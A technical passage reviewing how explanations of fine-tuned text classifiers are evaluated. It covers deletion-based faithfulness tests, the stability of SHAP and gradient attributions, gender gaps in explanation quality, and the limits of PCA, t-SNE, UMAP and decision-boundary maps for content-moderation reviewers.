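| RoBERTa | 47.1 | 31.7 | 37.4 | 23.5 |
| DistilBERT | 38.5 | 26.1 | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| DeBERTa | 49.3 | 33.2 | 39.8 | 25.1 |

SHAP also did best when only one or three tokens were masked. But the paper reports no scores for randomly chosen tokens, so it's unclear how much of each change would have come from masking any five tokens. The four hate speech detectors were also weak. They classified 85% to 91% of the tweets correctly, but only 5.8% of the tweets contained hate speech, so a detector that never flagged anything would have been right about 94% of the time.

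Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, compared attribution rankings with a random one. They replaced tokens with the unknown-word token, from the highest-ranked down, until the predicted class changed. For BERT on sentences from film reviews, this took 22% of the tokens with KernelSHAP's ranking, 38% with integrated gradients, 50% with the length of the gradient and 61% with the random ranking. On financial headlines the four rankings were much closer, at 60%, 68%, 68% and 72% respectively. KernelSHAP needed the fewest tokens in all 16 combinations of model and dataset. Some of its lead may come from the test's design, since KernelSHAP also hides words and reruns the classifier.

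These results and the experiments on planted cues favor different methods. In the planted-cue experiments, the length of the gradient found the cues in BERT more reliably than integrated gradients did. In the deletion tests, integrated gradients did at least as well as the length of the gradient in all 16 combinations.

The choice of measure also affects the margins. Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, propose a method that compares the classifier's internal activations for a text with those for texts it places in another class. They tested it on a fine-tuned BERT and four sets of reviews against eleven other methods, which did not include SHAP, LIME or integrated gradients. When they removed the most important tokens first, the method's AOPC was on average 1.3 times that of the best competitor, and it led by a factor of 2.25 on a second measure, based on the logarithm of the probability.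 When they removed the least important tokens first, its lead on the second measure shrank to a factor of 1.03.

Contrast-CAT also has an advantage that the comparison doesn't correct for. It produces many candidate explanations for a text, runs a deletion test on each, and averages only those that do clearly better than the rest. Guo and colleagues go further by training a neural network to produce explanations, using their ten measures to select its training examples. They then report that it scores best overall on the same ten measures. Such methods may learn to exploit flaws in the measures, and a high score doesn't imply that reviewers will find the explanation useful, as a later section describes.

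### Why a text with holes is a problem

The main objection to deletion tests is that a text with words deleted is unlike anything in the classifier's training data. Crothers and colleagues give the example of "The beautiful images and solemn words", to which their classifier assigned a 99.1% probability of being positive. Replacing "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" with the unknown-word token lowered the probability to 71.7%. Replacing "The" as well raised it to 86.0%, and leaving only "words" raised it further, to 94.8%.

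Deleting the same three words instead of replacing them lowered the probability only to 88.0%. The comprehensiveness of this explanation is therefore 0.27 if the software replaces the words and 0.11 if it deletes them. A classifier with two classes must assign one of them even to an input like "words", which few people would call a positive review, and its training did nothing to make that choice sensible.

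Crothers and colleagues also found that as they masked more tokens, the average embedding moved further from that of the intact texts, for both models and all four datasets they tried. In film review sentences of about 12 tokens, masking two moved texts well outside the region of the ordinary ones. Some movement is desirable, since removing a text's key words changes its meaning, so the erratic probabilities are probably stronger evidence.

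The objection is strongest when researchers use deletion tests to compare models. Crothers and colleagues compared BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for toxic Wikipedia comments, which performed almost equally well, scoring 90.3 and 90.7 on a measure that combines precision and recall. The team masked each comment's tokens in order of importance and recorded the share still unmasked when the predicted class changed, or zero if it never changed. BERT averaged 30.4% and RoBERTa 11.8%, which some researchers would read as a sign that BERT is easier to explain.

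But RoBERTa never changed its prediction for 86% of the comments, compared with 9% for BERT. Most of the comments were harmless, and masking words in a harmless comment shouldn't make it toxic. RoBERTa's low score therefore reflects sensible behaviour, while BERT apparently starts to call comments toxic once they contain enough unknown-word tokens. Among the comments whose class did change, the average would be about 84% for RoBERTa and 33% for BERT, which reverses the order. (These figures follow from dividing each model's average by the share of comments that changed.)

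Crothers and colleagues conclude that researchers can use such scores to compare explanations of one model, but not to compare the interpretability of different models. They suggest calling the property "sensitivity to iterative masking" instead of faithfulness. The same reasoning may explain part of Firmawan and Darnoto's results. They attribute the smaller changes on tweets to slang and implicit meaning, but most of their tweets contained no hate speech, and masking five tokens would rarely make such a tweet look hateful.

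Deleting words also makes it hard to test claims that a new way of training makes a model easier to explain. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) reports that training for robustness improved comprehensiveness and sufficiency for five attribution methods in most settings. But this compares different models, so the training may only have changed how the classifier reacts to missing words. Crothers and colleagues trained 32 classifiers on texts altered to fool them and found no consistent effect. For BERT on one set of online comments, the score for ordinary comments rose from 10.3% to between 32.1% and 80.5%, depending on the type of altered text, but on film reviews it barely changed.

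### Making missing words familiar to the classifier

One way to answer the objection is to train the classifier on texts with holes. Madsen and colleagues argue that an explanation is faithful only if it meets two conditions. The first, agreement, compares the change in the output that the attributions predict, Δ̂, with the change that someone observes after altering the input, Δ. The difference has to stay within a chosen tolerance:

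|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

The second condition, validity, is that the model was trained on alterations of the same kind. Replacing words with a mask token fails this condition for an ordinary classifier, which is their main objection to SHAP's usual baselines. Their own language model was trained to fill in masked text, with anywhere from none to all of the tokens hidden, so masking meets the condition. Madsen and others had applied the same idea to fine-tuning in 2024.

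Masked training removes the objection to the test, but it doesn't make every attribution correct. For the classifier that needs either "street" or "school", SHAP's 2.5 for each word would still not match the effect of masking one of them, so the explanation would meet the condition of validity and fail that of agreement. (Madsen and colleagues avoid this for single words by defining a word's attribution as the change when it alone is masked.)

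Developers must also choose labels for masked training texts. If "What ___ do you go to" keeps the label "asks for personal information", the classifier learns to guess the label from the remaining words. It may then rely less on "school" than the original classifier did. A team that wants to explain a classifier it already uses would have to replace it with the retrained one or accept that the explanation describes a different model.

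Other researchers leave the classifier unchanged and make the deletions less abrupt. A soft deletion test keeps each word's vector with a probability equal to the word's attribution score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and replaces the other vectors with zeros. The test uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order, and needs no fixed k.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a bias in the procedure that keeps each word with a probability equal to its score. Suppose one method gives three words the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.81, 0.49 and 0.25. Both methods rank the words in the same order, but the test keeps an average of 2.1 words for the first and only 1.55 for the second. The first will probably look better on sufficiency just because the model sees more of the text.

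Their correction raises every score to a power α, which they choose separately for each method so that the average survival probability equals a common target:

(1/m) Σ sᵢ^α = π

Here m is the number of words and π is the target. Squaring the first method's scores gives exactly the second method's scores, so the two methods tie after the correction. Huang and Chan repeat the test for different values of π because some methods identify a few decisive words, while others are better at covering all the evidence.

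They applied the corrected test to Llama and Mistral, two families of decoders that classify a text by generating a word such as "Negative" rather than using a separate classification layer. Their own method, which combines gradients with attention, did well on comprehensiveness, but no method led overall on sufficiency. The correction makes the comparison fairer but doesn't fully answer the original objection, because a vector of zeros corresponds to no word and is as unlike the model's training inputs as any mask.

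### Training the same classifier twice

Zafar and colleagues also tested whether explanations stay the same when a classifier is retrained. They trained each classifier twice on the same data and from the same pretrained encoder, changing only the random starting weights of the new layers on top. The two versions gave the same answer for the vast majority of test texts, and Zafar and colleagues compared their explanations for those texts.

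The overlap between two explanations is calculated from the highest-ranked quarter of the tokens in each. It equals the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one. In a text of 20 tokens, two lists of five that share four tokens overlap by 4/6, or 67%. Two random lists would overlap by roughly 14%. A second test compared the trained classifier with an "untrained" one, whose top layers still had random weights. The table shows average overlaps over the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

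| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and untrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad (an average over noisy copies of the input) | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

An overlap of 65% means the lists share about four tokens out of five. A platform that retrained its classifier could show a reviewer somewhat different words to explain the same flag on the same message. Zafar and colleagues count this as a failure of the explanations, because two models that compute the same function should get the same attributions.

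But two classifiers can give the same answers and still compute different functions. SHAP uses only the classifier's outputs, so exact SHAP values would be identical if the two versions' outputs matched on every text, including every partly hidden one. Apart from sampling noise, the differences in SHAP values must come from texts on which the outputs differ. Both sets of values may well be faithful to their classifiers, which rely on different words. Caraker and colleagues' proof that no complete ranking can be both faithful and stable addresses this situation.

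The comparison with the untrained classifier looks more damaging, at least for the gradient methods, which highlighted much the same words whether or not the top layers were trained. But Zafar and colleagues randomised only those layers and kept the fine-tuned encoder beneath them. The random top layers still receive embeddings from the fine-tuned encoder, so the words that change the embedding most will probably change the output too. KernelSHAP distinguished trained from untrained classifiers much better, except for RoBERTa on full-length film reviews, where its overlap was 85% with the untrained classifier and only 50% between the two trained ones.

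Every method also beat random scores in the deletion test on the untrained classifiers. Zafar and colleagues treat this as another failure, which seems too harsh, because a classifier with random top layers still computes a score and a faithful method should find the words that change it. Their advice to measure deletion scores for an untrained model too is sound, though, because good scores don't show that the classifier has learned anything useful.

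Kamp and colleagues suggest almost the opposite use, treating comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores near zero as a sign that a model has found no pattern to exploit. Their classifiers, trained on random labels, scored between −0.07 and 0.01 on these measures. The two results are probably compatible. A classifier that has learned nothing tends to give probabilities near 50%, so a small change can flip the predicted class, which improves the score on Zafar and colleagues' measure, while the probability hardly moves.

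These differences arise by accident, but earlier studies that Zafar and colleagues cite show that people can also deliberately make explanation methods produce misleading results.

### Sentences instead of words

If several words in a text provide the same evidence, small differences between models can change which of them ranks highest. Grouping words should reduce this problem. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) repeated both tests with whole sentences, using film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles. They scored each sentence either by adding up its tokens' scores or by having SHAP hide whole sentences.

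The two trained classifiers agreed more on sentences than on tokens, while the trained and untrained classifiers agreed less on sentences than on tokens. Both results are desirable. For BERT on film reviews, the trained and untrained classifiers' top quarters of sentences had no overlap in almost half of the cases. The lower agreement between trained and untrained classifiers is the more convincing result. A text has few sentences, so two short lists can easily match by luck, which favors the desired result when both classifiers are trained but works against it when one is untrained.

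Scoring sentences instead of words also made SHAP's estimates more consistent from run to run, since a review with ten sentences has only 1,024 possible subsets of sentences. People who labelled texts with highlighted sentences were more accurate than those who saw highlighted words, and took no longer. The approach is less useful for chat, where a message such as "What school do you go to" is a single sentence and highlighting it would add no information beyond the flag itself.

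### Texts from another domain

Classifiers often have to classify texts that differ from their training data, for example after a platform opens to a new group of users. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) fine-tuned BERT on one dataset and tested explanations on another, without retraining. In many cases both deletion scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, improved, although they had expected the scores to get worse.

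Random scores improved too, and sometimes beat real attribution methods, so the better numbers don't show that the explanations had become more faithful. Perhaps the classifier was less confident on unfamiliar texts, so removing almost any word changed its output. Only one method, which multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, consistently beat random scores and all the other methods. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend using a method on texts from a new domain only if it beats random scores there.

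*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* used the same six pairs of datasets and found the opposite tendency, with higher scores on familiar texts for every dataset except Yelp reviews. The attribution methods usually beat random scores. The effect of a new domain seems to depend on training details, so a team can't assume that a method that passed its tests last year will pass them on this year's messages.

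Firmawan and Darnoto also describe part of their work as a test across domains, but they fine-tuned separate classifiers for film reviews and tweets, then measured how well SHAP and attention agreed on 50 neutral sentences. This shows how the two methods compare in different classifiers, but not what happens when a single classifier is given unfamiliar texts.

### Sentences about women and men

An average score can hide differences between groups of people. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, tested whether explanations are equally good for texts about women and men. They applied six attribution methods to four BERT-family models and GPT-2, and measured faithfulness, stability under small changes to the input, and how strongly the scores concentrate on a few words. They ran each experiment five times.

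Two of the datasets came from GECOBench, in which pairs of sentences differ only in gendered words, and the classifier had to identify the gender. A third contained statements such as "As a woman CFO, she cut budgets ruthlessly", and the classifier had to decide whether each one matched a stereotype. The fourth was a table of criminal records converted into short texts, so its results may not generalize well to natural language.

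Of 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, measure and run, 72.4% showed a statistically significant difference between the sexes. In 54.8%, the gap was also at least 0.2 standard deviations, by convention a small effect. All six methods showed such gaps. Integrated gradients did best, with gaps in 49% of its combinations, compared with 59% for SHAP.

The type of deletion also affected the results. On the stereotype statements, ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores differed significantly between the sexes in 71.5% of runs. Scores from the soft versions, which hide parts of each word's vector, differed significantly in fewer than 20% of runs on those statements, but in more than 95% on the gender classification task.

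Dhaini and colleagues also trained BERT and GPT-2 from scratch on the gender classification data, to rule out biases from general training. More than 80% of the runs still showed significant differences. They conclude that the explanation methods themselves contribute to the disparity.

The asymmetry may have a simpler cause in this task. The classifier has to label every text "male" or "female", even one without gendered words. If it labels such texts male, removing "she" and "her" changes its prediction for a female sentence, but removing "he" and "his" doesn't change its prediction for a male one. Comprehensiveness would then be much higher for female sentences, even if the explanations always highlighted the right words. A model trained from scratch on perfectly balanced data would have the same asymmetry.

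Dhaini and colleagues' results partly support this reading. For each model, the different attribution methods often favoured the same sex on faithfulness measures, and they accept that which sex is favoured depends more on the model than on the method. The stereotype statements are better evidence of a real disparity, because gender affects their label but is not the label itself. A platform checking its own explanations could compare deletion scores between messages that mention women and messages that mention men, but should do so separately for flagged and unflagged messages.

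### SHAP on a model's internal features

Researchers can also change a model's internal values directly, which avoids the gaps left by deleting words. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this with GPT-2 in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an internal vector as a long list of features. Most features are zero for any given text, and people can often identify what the others respond to.

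They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using these features, and it classified 76% of the reviews correctly. They then used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the probe's decision, averaged over 2,000 sentences. To measure a feature's real effect, they increased it inside GPT-2 and recorded the change in the log odds of "wonderful" against "awful" as the next word.

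Across the 116 features examined, the size of the SHAP score correlated only weakly with the size of the effect (0.256). The correlation for direction was −0.054, which is indistinguishable from zero. The probe's plain weights predicted direction fairly well (0.410) but size hardly at all. A probe with an extra nonlinear layer gave similar results for SHAP, with a correlation of 0.279 for size and no reliable prediction of direction.

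The failure on direction is not very surprising, at least for the linear probe. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP values are positive in some texts and negative in others, so they largely cancel out over many texts. Their signed mean is therefore close to zero, and its sign depends mainly on which texts were sampled.

Scores for single sentences avoid this cancellation and correlated better with the direction of the effect, though still weakly. Among the features active in a sentence, the correlation was 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the nonlinear one, compared with −0.311 and −0.438 for the averaged scores.

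The experiment is also a harder test of SHAP than explaining a classifier would be. SHAP explained the probe, but the intervention measured what GPT-2 would write next. If the probe relies on features that don't affect whether GPT-2 writes "wonderful" or "awful", a perfect explanation of the probe would fail the test. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design to find out whether SHAP identifies features that matter to the language model. They used one small model, one layer and one task, and when they repeated the analysis with random samples of 20 features, none of the correlations remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

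Their results for agreement between methods apply more widely. SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another in the nonlinear probe, far above their correlations with the measured effects. These methods share many assumptions, including the baseline in this experiment, so they can easily make the same mistake. Three methods highlighting the same word is therefore less reassuring than a review team might reasonably think.

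Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested SHAP on edited sentences, where they knew what had changed. They added a positive or negative clause to neutral sentences and deleted the only emotional word from other sentences. SHAP scored a changed feature above a randomly chosen unchanged one 79% of the time after additions, but only 52% of the time after deletions, where guessing would give 50%. They suspect that a deletion shifts many features slightly, so that no single one stands out. A reviewer may face a similar limit when a message's score depends partly on something missing, such as a greeting or a name.

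## How embedding maps are made and how they relate to a decision

An embedding map's usefulness to a reviewer depends on how the dots' positions relate to the classifier's score. Researchers cannot test the map by deleting the highest-ranked words, because it does not score words.

### Which vector becomes a dot

Standard BERT has twelve layers, and each outputs a vector of 768 numbers for every token. A ten-token message therefore has 120 vectors, but the map can show only one of them, or an average. The obvious choice is the vector that the classifier's final layer uses, which belongs to the start marker in BERT and to the last real token in a decoder.

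Many maps plot something other than the start marker's vector, such as the average over all tokens that Crothers and colleagues plotted. On such a map, a message could lie among harmless ones and still get a high score, even if the map and the classifier are both free of errors. Even the start marker's vector can differ slightly from the one used to compute the score, because widely used software for BERT passes it through one more small layer first. A useful caption would name both the token and the layer plotted.

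### PCA, and a decision it can hide

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest way to get from 768 numbers to two. It finds the direction u₁ along which the embeddings vary most, then the direction u₂ that varies most among those perpendicular to u₁. If h̄ is the average embedding, a text with the embedding h gets the map coordinates

y₁ = u₁ · (h − h̄) and y₂ = u₂ · (h − h̄)

A PCA map projects the data onto two directions and discards any variation outside them. PCA doesn't use the final layer's weights, so the directions it keeps may not matter to the classifier's decision.

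For example, suppose an embedding has three numbers instead of 768, and the final layer uses only the third, so that the score is z = h₃. The platform flags any message with a score above 0. One message has the embedding (1, 1, 2) and another has (1, 1, −2). Their scores are 2 and −2, or probabilities of 88% and 12%, so the platform flags only the first. A map of the first two coordinates puts both messages at the same point, (1, 1).

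PCA would draw this map if the three coordinates were uncorrelated and had variances of 9, 6 and 4. The map would keep 15/19, or 79%, of the variance but lose everything that the decision depends on. Distance on the map can also mislead in the other direction, since messages at (5, 1, 2) and (−5, 1, 2) are ten units apart but have identical scores.

The same problem exists in 768 dimensions. The score is z = w · h + b, where w is the vector of the final layer's weights, so an embedding can move any distance in the 767 dimensions perpendicular to w without changing the decision. A team that wants positions to reflect the decision could use the score as one axis and PCA for the other. The threshold would then be a straight line, with every dot on the side that matches the classifier's decision.

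### t-SNE and UMAP

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE in 2008. It tries to keep neighbours together and accepts distortions of larger distances. It starts by turning the distances between the original embeddings x into probabilities:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

For each text i, these probabilities add up to 1, and the closest texts get most of the total. t-SNE then combines the two directions into pᵢⱼ = [p(j|i) + p(i|j)] / 2n, where n is the number of texts. It measures closeness between the positions y on the map with a different formula:

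qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖ≠ₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

Finally, it moves the dots step by step to minimise

C = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

where the sum runs over all pairs. C is zero only if every pair is as close on the map, relative to the other pairs, as in the original space. Suppose two texts have p = 0.01 but the map gives them q = 0.001. This pair adds 0.01 × ln 10, or 0.023, to the cost. With the two values swapped, the pair contributes −0.0023. Tearing neighbours apart is therefore expensive, while t-SNE penalises placing unrelated texts together only indirectly: the q values must add up to 1, so closeness given to one pair is unavailable to others.

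The user sets the perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that count for each text. It equals 2ᴴ, where H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i). If a text had 30 equally close neighbours and all others were extremely far away, its perplexity would be 30. The software adjusts σᵢ for each text to reach the chosen perplexity, so σᵢ is small in crowded regions and large in sparse ones. Raising the perplexity spreads the weight from each text's few closest neighbours to more of the surrounding texts.

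UMAP builds a network of nearest neighbours and then arranges it on the plane. Islam and Fleischer (2025), in *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP*, write its map closeness as qᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + a‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖^(2b)), with a = 1.58 and b = 0.89 by default, and its cost as

L = Σ [ −pᵢⱼ log qᵢⱼ − (1 − pᵢⱼ) log(1 − qᵢⱼ) ]

The first term pulls linked texts together and the second pushes texts apart. To save time, the software pushes apart only randomly sampled pairs. The number of neighbours determines how far the network extends around each text, and the minimum distance determines how close together the dots can be.

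*DeepView* (Schulz, Hinder and Hammer, 2019) gives formulas for UMAP in which the strength of the link between two texts, pᵢⱼ, falls with distance only beyond a text's nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour therefore always gets a link of full strength, 1, however far away it is. As a result, a message unlike anything else in the data may still appear beside other messages on the map.

The tightness of a UMAP cluster also depends on how far the software moves the dots at each step. Islam and Fleischer show that as two dots approach each other, the pull between them grows relative to their distance, so a large step overshoots and leaves them further apart. UMAP compensates by shrinking its steps over time. When Islam and Fleischer kept the step size constant on a dataset of handwritten digits, the average distance between neighbours on the map rose from 0.56 to 1.71.

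With both methods, a dot's position depends on the other texts in the map. The classifier's score for a message doesn't change when a team adds last week's messages to the plot, but the message's position can. It can also change with the settings. Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification*, tried 20 combinations of neighbour count and minimum distance for a classifier of telescope images. They chose one by how widely it spread the dots, and state that this is not an objective measure of quality. (The next section covers false clusters and unstable maps.)

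### How fine-tuning moves the classes apart

Training tends to separate the embeddings by class. Let y be a text's label, 1 for the flagged class and 0 otherwise, and let p be the classifier's probability for the flagged class. The gradient of the usual training loss with respect to the text's embedding is (p − y)w. Training moves against the gradient, so it tends to push texts labelled 1 along w and texts labelled 0 the opposite way. The push is strongest for texts that the classifier gets badly wrong. However, the embeddings can't move independently, because all texts pass through the same layers.

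Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, found that fine-tuning mostly changed the model's top layers. They measured the similarity between each pair of vectors for 5,000 tokens, before and after fine-tuning, and correlated the two sets of similarities. For a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was still 0.84 at the second-to-last layer. Accuracy on this task fell significantly only when they froze even the last two layers. A map of an early layer would therefore look much the same with or without fine-tuning.

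Fine-tuning also changed BERT's vectors less for Wikipedia sentences than for sentences from the training domain. The separation on a map of familiar messages may therefore not carry over to messages from a new group of users.

Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, measured whether texts with the same label moved together, which Merchant and colleagues did not. They divided the embeddings into non-overlapping clusters that each contain a single label. For a dataset of questions sorted into 50 types, standard BERT's embeddings formed 162 clusters before fine-tuning and 51 after. In a task that sorts prepositions by function, the labels were already separable before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning still widened the gap between each of the 40 labels and its nearest neighbour.

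Fine-tuning can also remove distinctions. When Zhou and Srikumar instead trained BERT to recognise parts of speech, a task in which all prepositions belong to one class, the gaps shrank for all 40 functions. A new classifier trained to recognise the functions from these embeddings was right 83.2% of the time, down from 87.8% with the original BERT. Similarly, a harassment classifier with only two labels could draw threats and crude jokes together because they share a label. A reviewer who saw them side by side on the map couldn't conclude from this that they mean similar things.

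*Targeted Visualization of the Backbone of Encoder LLMs* (Roberts, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) mapped 250 texts that the classifiers had not seen in training, for each of several tasks, and checked whether each text's predicted label matched that of its five nearest neighbours on the map. With fine-tuned BERT, the labels disagreed for about 2% of texts. With a frozen BERT, where only the classification layers on top were trained, they disagreed for 27%. All these studies used BERT models, so they don't show how closely the last-token vectors of decoders follow the pattern.

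### Why a separated map is weak evidence

Roberts and colleagues colour their maps by the labels that the classifier predicted, not the true ones. A map coloured this way can be tidy even if the classifier is often wrong, as a comparison of their accuracy figures and maps for fine-tuned BERT shows.

| Task | Correct predictions | Texts whose predicted label differs from their map neighbours' |
|---|---|---|
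| Film review sentences, positive or negative | 92% | 2.0% |
| Sentences, grammatical or not | 81% | 0.8% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (large dataset) | 84% | 4.4% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (small dataset) | 68% | 3.6% |

On the small dataset, the classifier was wrong about a third of the time, but its map was almost as well separated as the one for film reviews. This is to be expected if the colours mostly reproduce the classifier's own output. The final layer splits the embedding space with a flat boundary, and fine-tuning has moved most texts away from it, so neighbouring texts usually fall on the same side, whether or not that side is correct.

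A classifier can also be accurate when its map is untidy. The film review classifier built on frozen BERT was right 80% of the time, but Roberts and colleagues write that its map looked random with respect to the classes. The embeddings contained information about the classes, but it wasn't prominent enough to determine which texts were neighbours.

Separation means even less when the map shows training texts. A classifier that had memorised random labels could separate its training data perfectly and still do no better than chance on new messages. Zhou and Srikumar found a less extreme divergence between training and test data. They measured the distances between labels in each set and correlated the two sets of distances. Fine-tuning a small version of BERT lowered this correlation in all four tasks where they could compute it, including a fall from 0.82 to 0.44 on the preposition functions.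 The classifier's accuracy still rose in three of the four tasks, so the divergence is usually harmless for predictions, but a map of the training data can be a poor guide to the layout of new messages.

Some developers train a model specifically to separate the classes, then present the embedding map as evidence that their method works. Ahmed, Raza and colleagues (2026) did this for fraudulent job advertisements in *Beyond Accuracy*, using a small network on top of older word vectors rather than a fine-tuned language model. Part of their training loss pulls each class towards its centre and pushes the other class away. Their maps show the classes separating as training proceeds, which confirms that the training separated the classes as intended, but not that the separation improved classification. In their own comparison, two simpler variants scored slightly higher on average on a measure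 that combines precision and recall (0.981 and 0.982, against 0.971), though the difference came mainly from one of five training runs.

Their test data may also have been easier to classify than real advertisements. Ahmed and colleagues balanced the classes by generating synthetic fraudulent posts from the real ones. If the test set had contained only a fifth of the 866 real fraudulent posts, or about 173, the 13 that one variant missed in one run would mean a detection rate of 92.5%. They report an average of 99.5%, with very little variation between runs. The test set therefore seems to have included synthetic posts, some of which may closely resemble training examples.

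### Checks that add information

Colouring held-out texts by their true labels fixes the most obvious problem by showing errors as dots of the wrong colour. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues use separate colours for correct detections, correct rejections, false alarms and misses. In their telescope images, most mistakes lay near the border between the classes. False alarms deep inside a cluster of violations would worry a review team more, because there the map would give a reviewer false confidence.

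Comparing maps of the same texts before and after fine-tuning shows how much of the separation came from training. If flagged and harmless messages already form separate groups in the original BERT, the classes may differ in topic or dialect, and someone should check whether the classifier relies on that difference. If the groups appear only after fine-tuning, they reflect the training labels, including any mistakes in them. Neither result shows whether a particular flag is correct.

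A reviewer's tool can also skip the projection and list a flagged message's nearest neighbours in the full 768 dimensions. This would distinguish the points (1, 1, 2) and (1, 1, −2) in the three-dimensional example, which coincide on the map but are four units apart in the original space. The list is most useful if it includes reviewers' past verdicts on those neighbours. If reviewers had cleared four of the five most similar messages, there would be reason to doubt the flag. However, a text's neighbours also depend on the model. Roberts and colleagues compared map neighbourhoods between models for film reviews, on a scale where 1 means identical neighbours. Two fine-tuned models scored 0.5 when compared with each other, but the frozen model scored below 0.1 when compared with the fine-tuned ones.

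### A map names no cause

None of these checks shows why a message landed where it did. The harassment classifier, for example, learned "finna" as a shortcut. If the word pushes a harmless message's embedding along w, the score rises and the dot moves into the cluster of violations. The high score and the dot's position both come from that mistaken embedding, so they don't give a reviewer two independent pieces of evidence. To find the cause, someone would have to change "finna" to "going to" and run the classifier again.

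Colouring the map by a suspected cause doesn't show whether it affects the score. In the three-dimensional example, colours for positive and negative values of the first coordinate would separate perfectly, although that coordinate has no effect on the score. Real embeddings also contain a lot of information that doesn't affect the score. Merchant and colleagues trained small classifiers to recover grammatical features from BERT's vectors and found that most worked nearly as well after BERT was fine-tuned as before. Earlier studies they cite found that fine-tuned models often ignore grammar and rely on simple cues. A clear cluster of messages in one dialect would therefore show that the model represents the dialect, which is a good reason to test whether the score depends on it.

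### Drawing the decision boundary into the map

Some methods colour the background of the map as well as the dots, to show what the classifier would decide at each point. Schulz and colleagues' method, DeepView, works in four steps:

1. Project the texts to two dimensions with UMAP, using a distance that takes the classifier's output into account.
2. Lay a fine grid over the map and convert each grid point back into a full-length vector.
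3. Run the classifier on these vectors.
4. Colour the background by the predicted class, with paler colours where the classifier is less certain.

For the distance between texts x and y, DeepView places points p₀, p₁, …, pₙ along the straight line between their embeddings and adds up

d(x, y) = Σ [ (1 − λ) d_JS( f(pᵢ₋₁), f(pᵢ) ) + λ d_S(pᵢ₋₁, pᵢ) ]

Here f is the classifier's output, d_JS measures how much that output changes from one point to the next, and d_S is an ordinary distance. Only ordinary distance counts when λ = 1. When λ = 0, only changes in the output count, so the map reflects the decision faithfully but hides every other difference. For example, the messages (1, 1, 2) and (1, 1, −2) are then about 0.61 apart, so the map can separate them, but (5, 1, 2) and (−5, 1, 2) have a distance of zero because the output never changes between them.

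The choice of λ alone can make the clusters on a map look tidy. For frozen BERT, Roberts and colleagues reduced the disagreement between neighbours from 27% to 2% by lowering λ from 1 to 0.8, without changing the texts, embeddings or classifier. Readers need to know λ to judge whether a map's clusters come from the embeddings or from the predictions that the software mixed in.

Grid points can't be converted back into vectors exactly, because a flat map has lost some of the information needed. In the three-dimensional example, the map point (1, 1) stands for every vector (1, 1, t). The true decision is "flag" when t is positive and "don't flag" when it is negative, but the background can have only one colour at that point. The software therefore has to pick one value of t, which DeepView does by blending the embeddings of nearby texts.

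In *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, Wang and Telea (2024) examined what three such methods, including DeepView, display. They used flower measurements with only three features so that they could draw the whole space and compare it with the maps. Each map showed only a curved surface running through the space, and the boundary on the map was the line where that surface crossed the classifier's real boundary. One classifier's region for a class consisted of two separate pieces, but only one of the three maps, not DeepView's, showed both. In data with more dimensions, the back-converted points still formed a two-dimensional surface. The coloured background for a 768-dimensional embedding is therefore a tiny sample of the possible inputs.

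The surface also depends on the method. *Investigating desirable properties of inverse projections* reports that different ways of converting map points back into vectors give significantly different maps of the same model. *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of Decision-Map Techniques for Explaining Classification Models* (2023) tested the same three methods as Wang and Telea on several measures, such as whether a data point keeps its predicted class after being placed on the map and converted back. No method was best on every measure. For fine-tuned BERT, Roberts and colleagues found that the background matched the predicted class of about 99% of the texts even at λ = 1. That figure covers only the places where a text lies, and a background point between texts stands for a vector that may not correspond to any possible message.

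*LCIP* (Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial remedy, tested on images. A network learns 16 extra numbers that capture what the projection lost, and the user can adjust them to move the surface through the space. In the three-dimensional example, moving a slider for t at the point (1, 1) would switch the background from one decision to the other. The user can see the missing information this way, but only one surface at a time.

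When a fine-tuned text classifier has two classes and a linear final layer, its real boundary in the embedding space is flat, so any bends or islands in the boundary drawn on the map come from the projection and the conversion back. A dot's distance from the drawn boundary is also a poor substitute for its distance from the real one, which is |z| / ‖w‖. The size of the classifier's score, z, already gives that distance up to a fixed factor.

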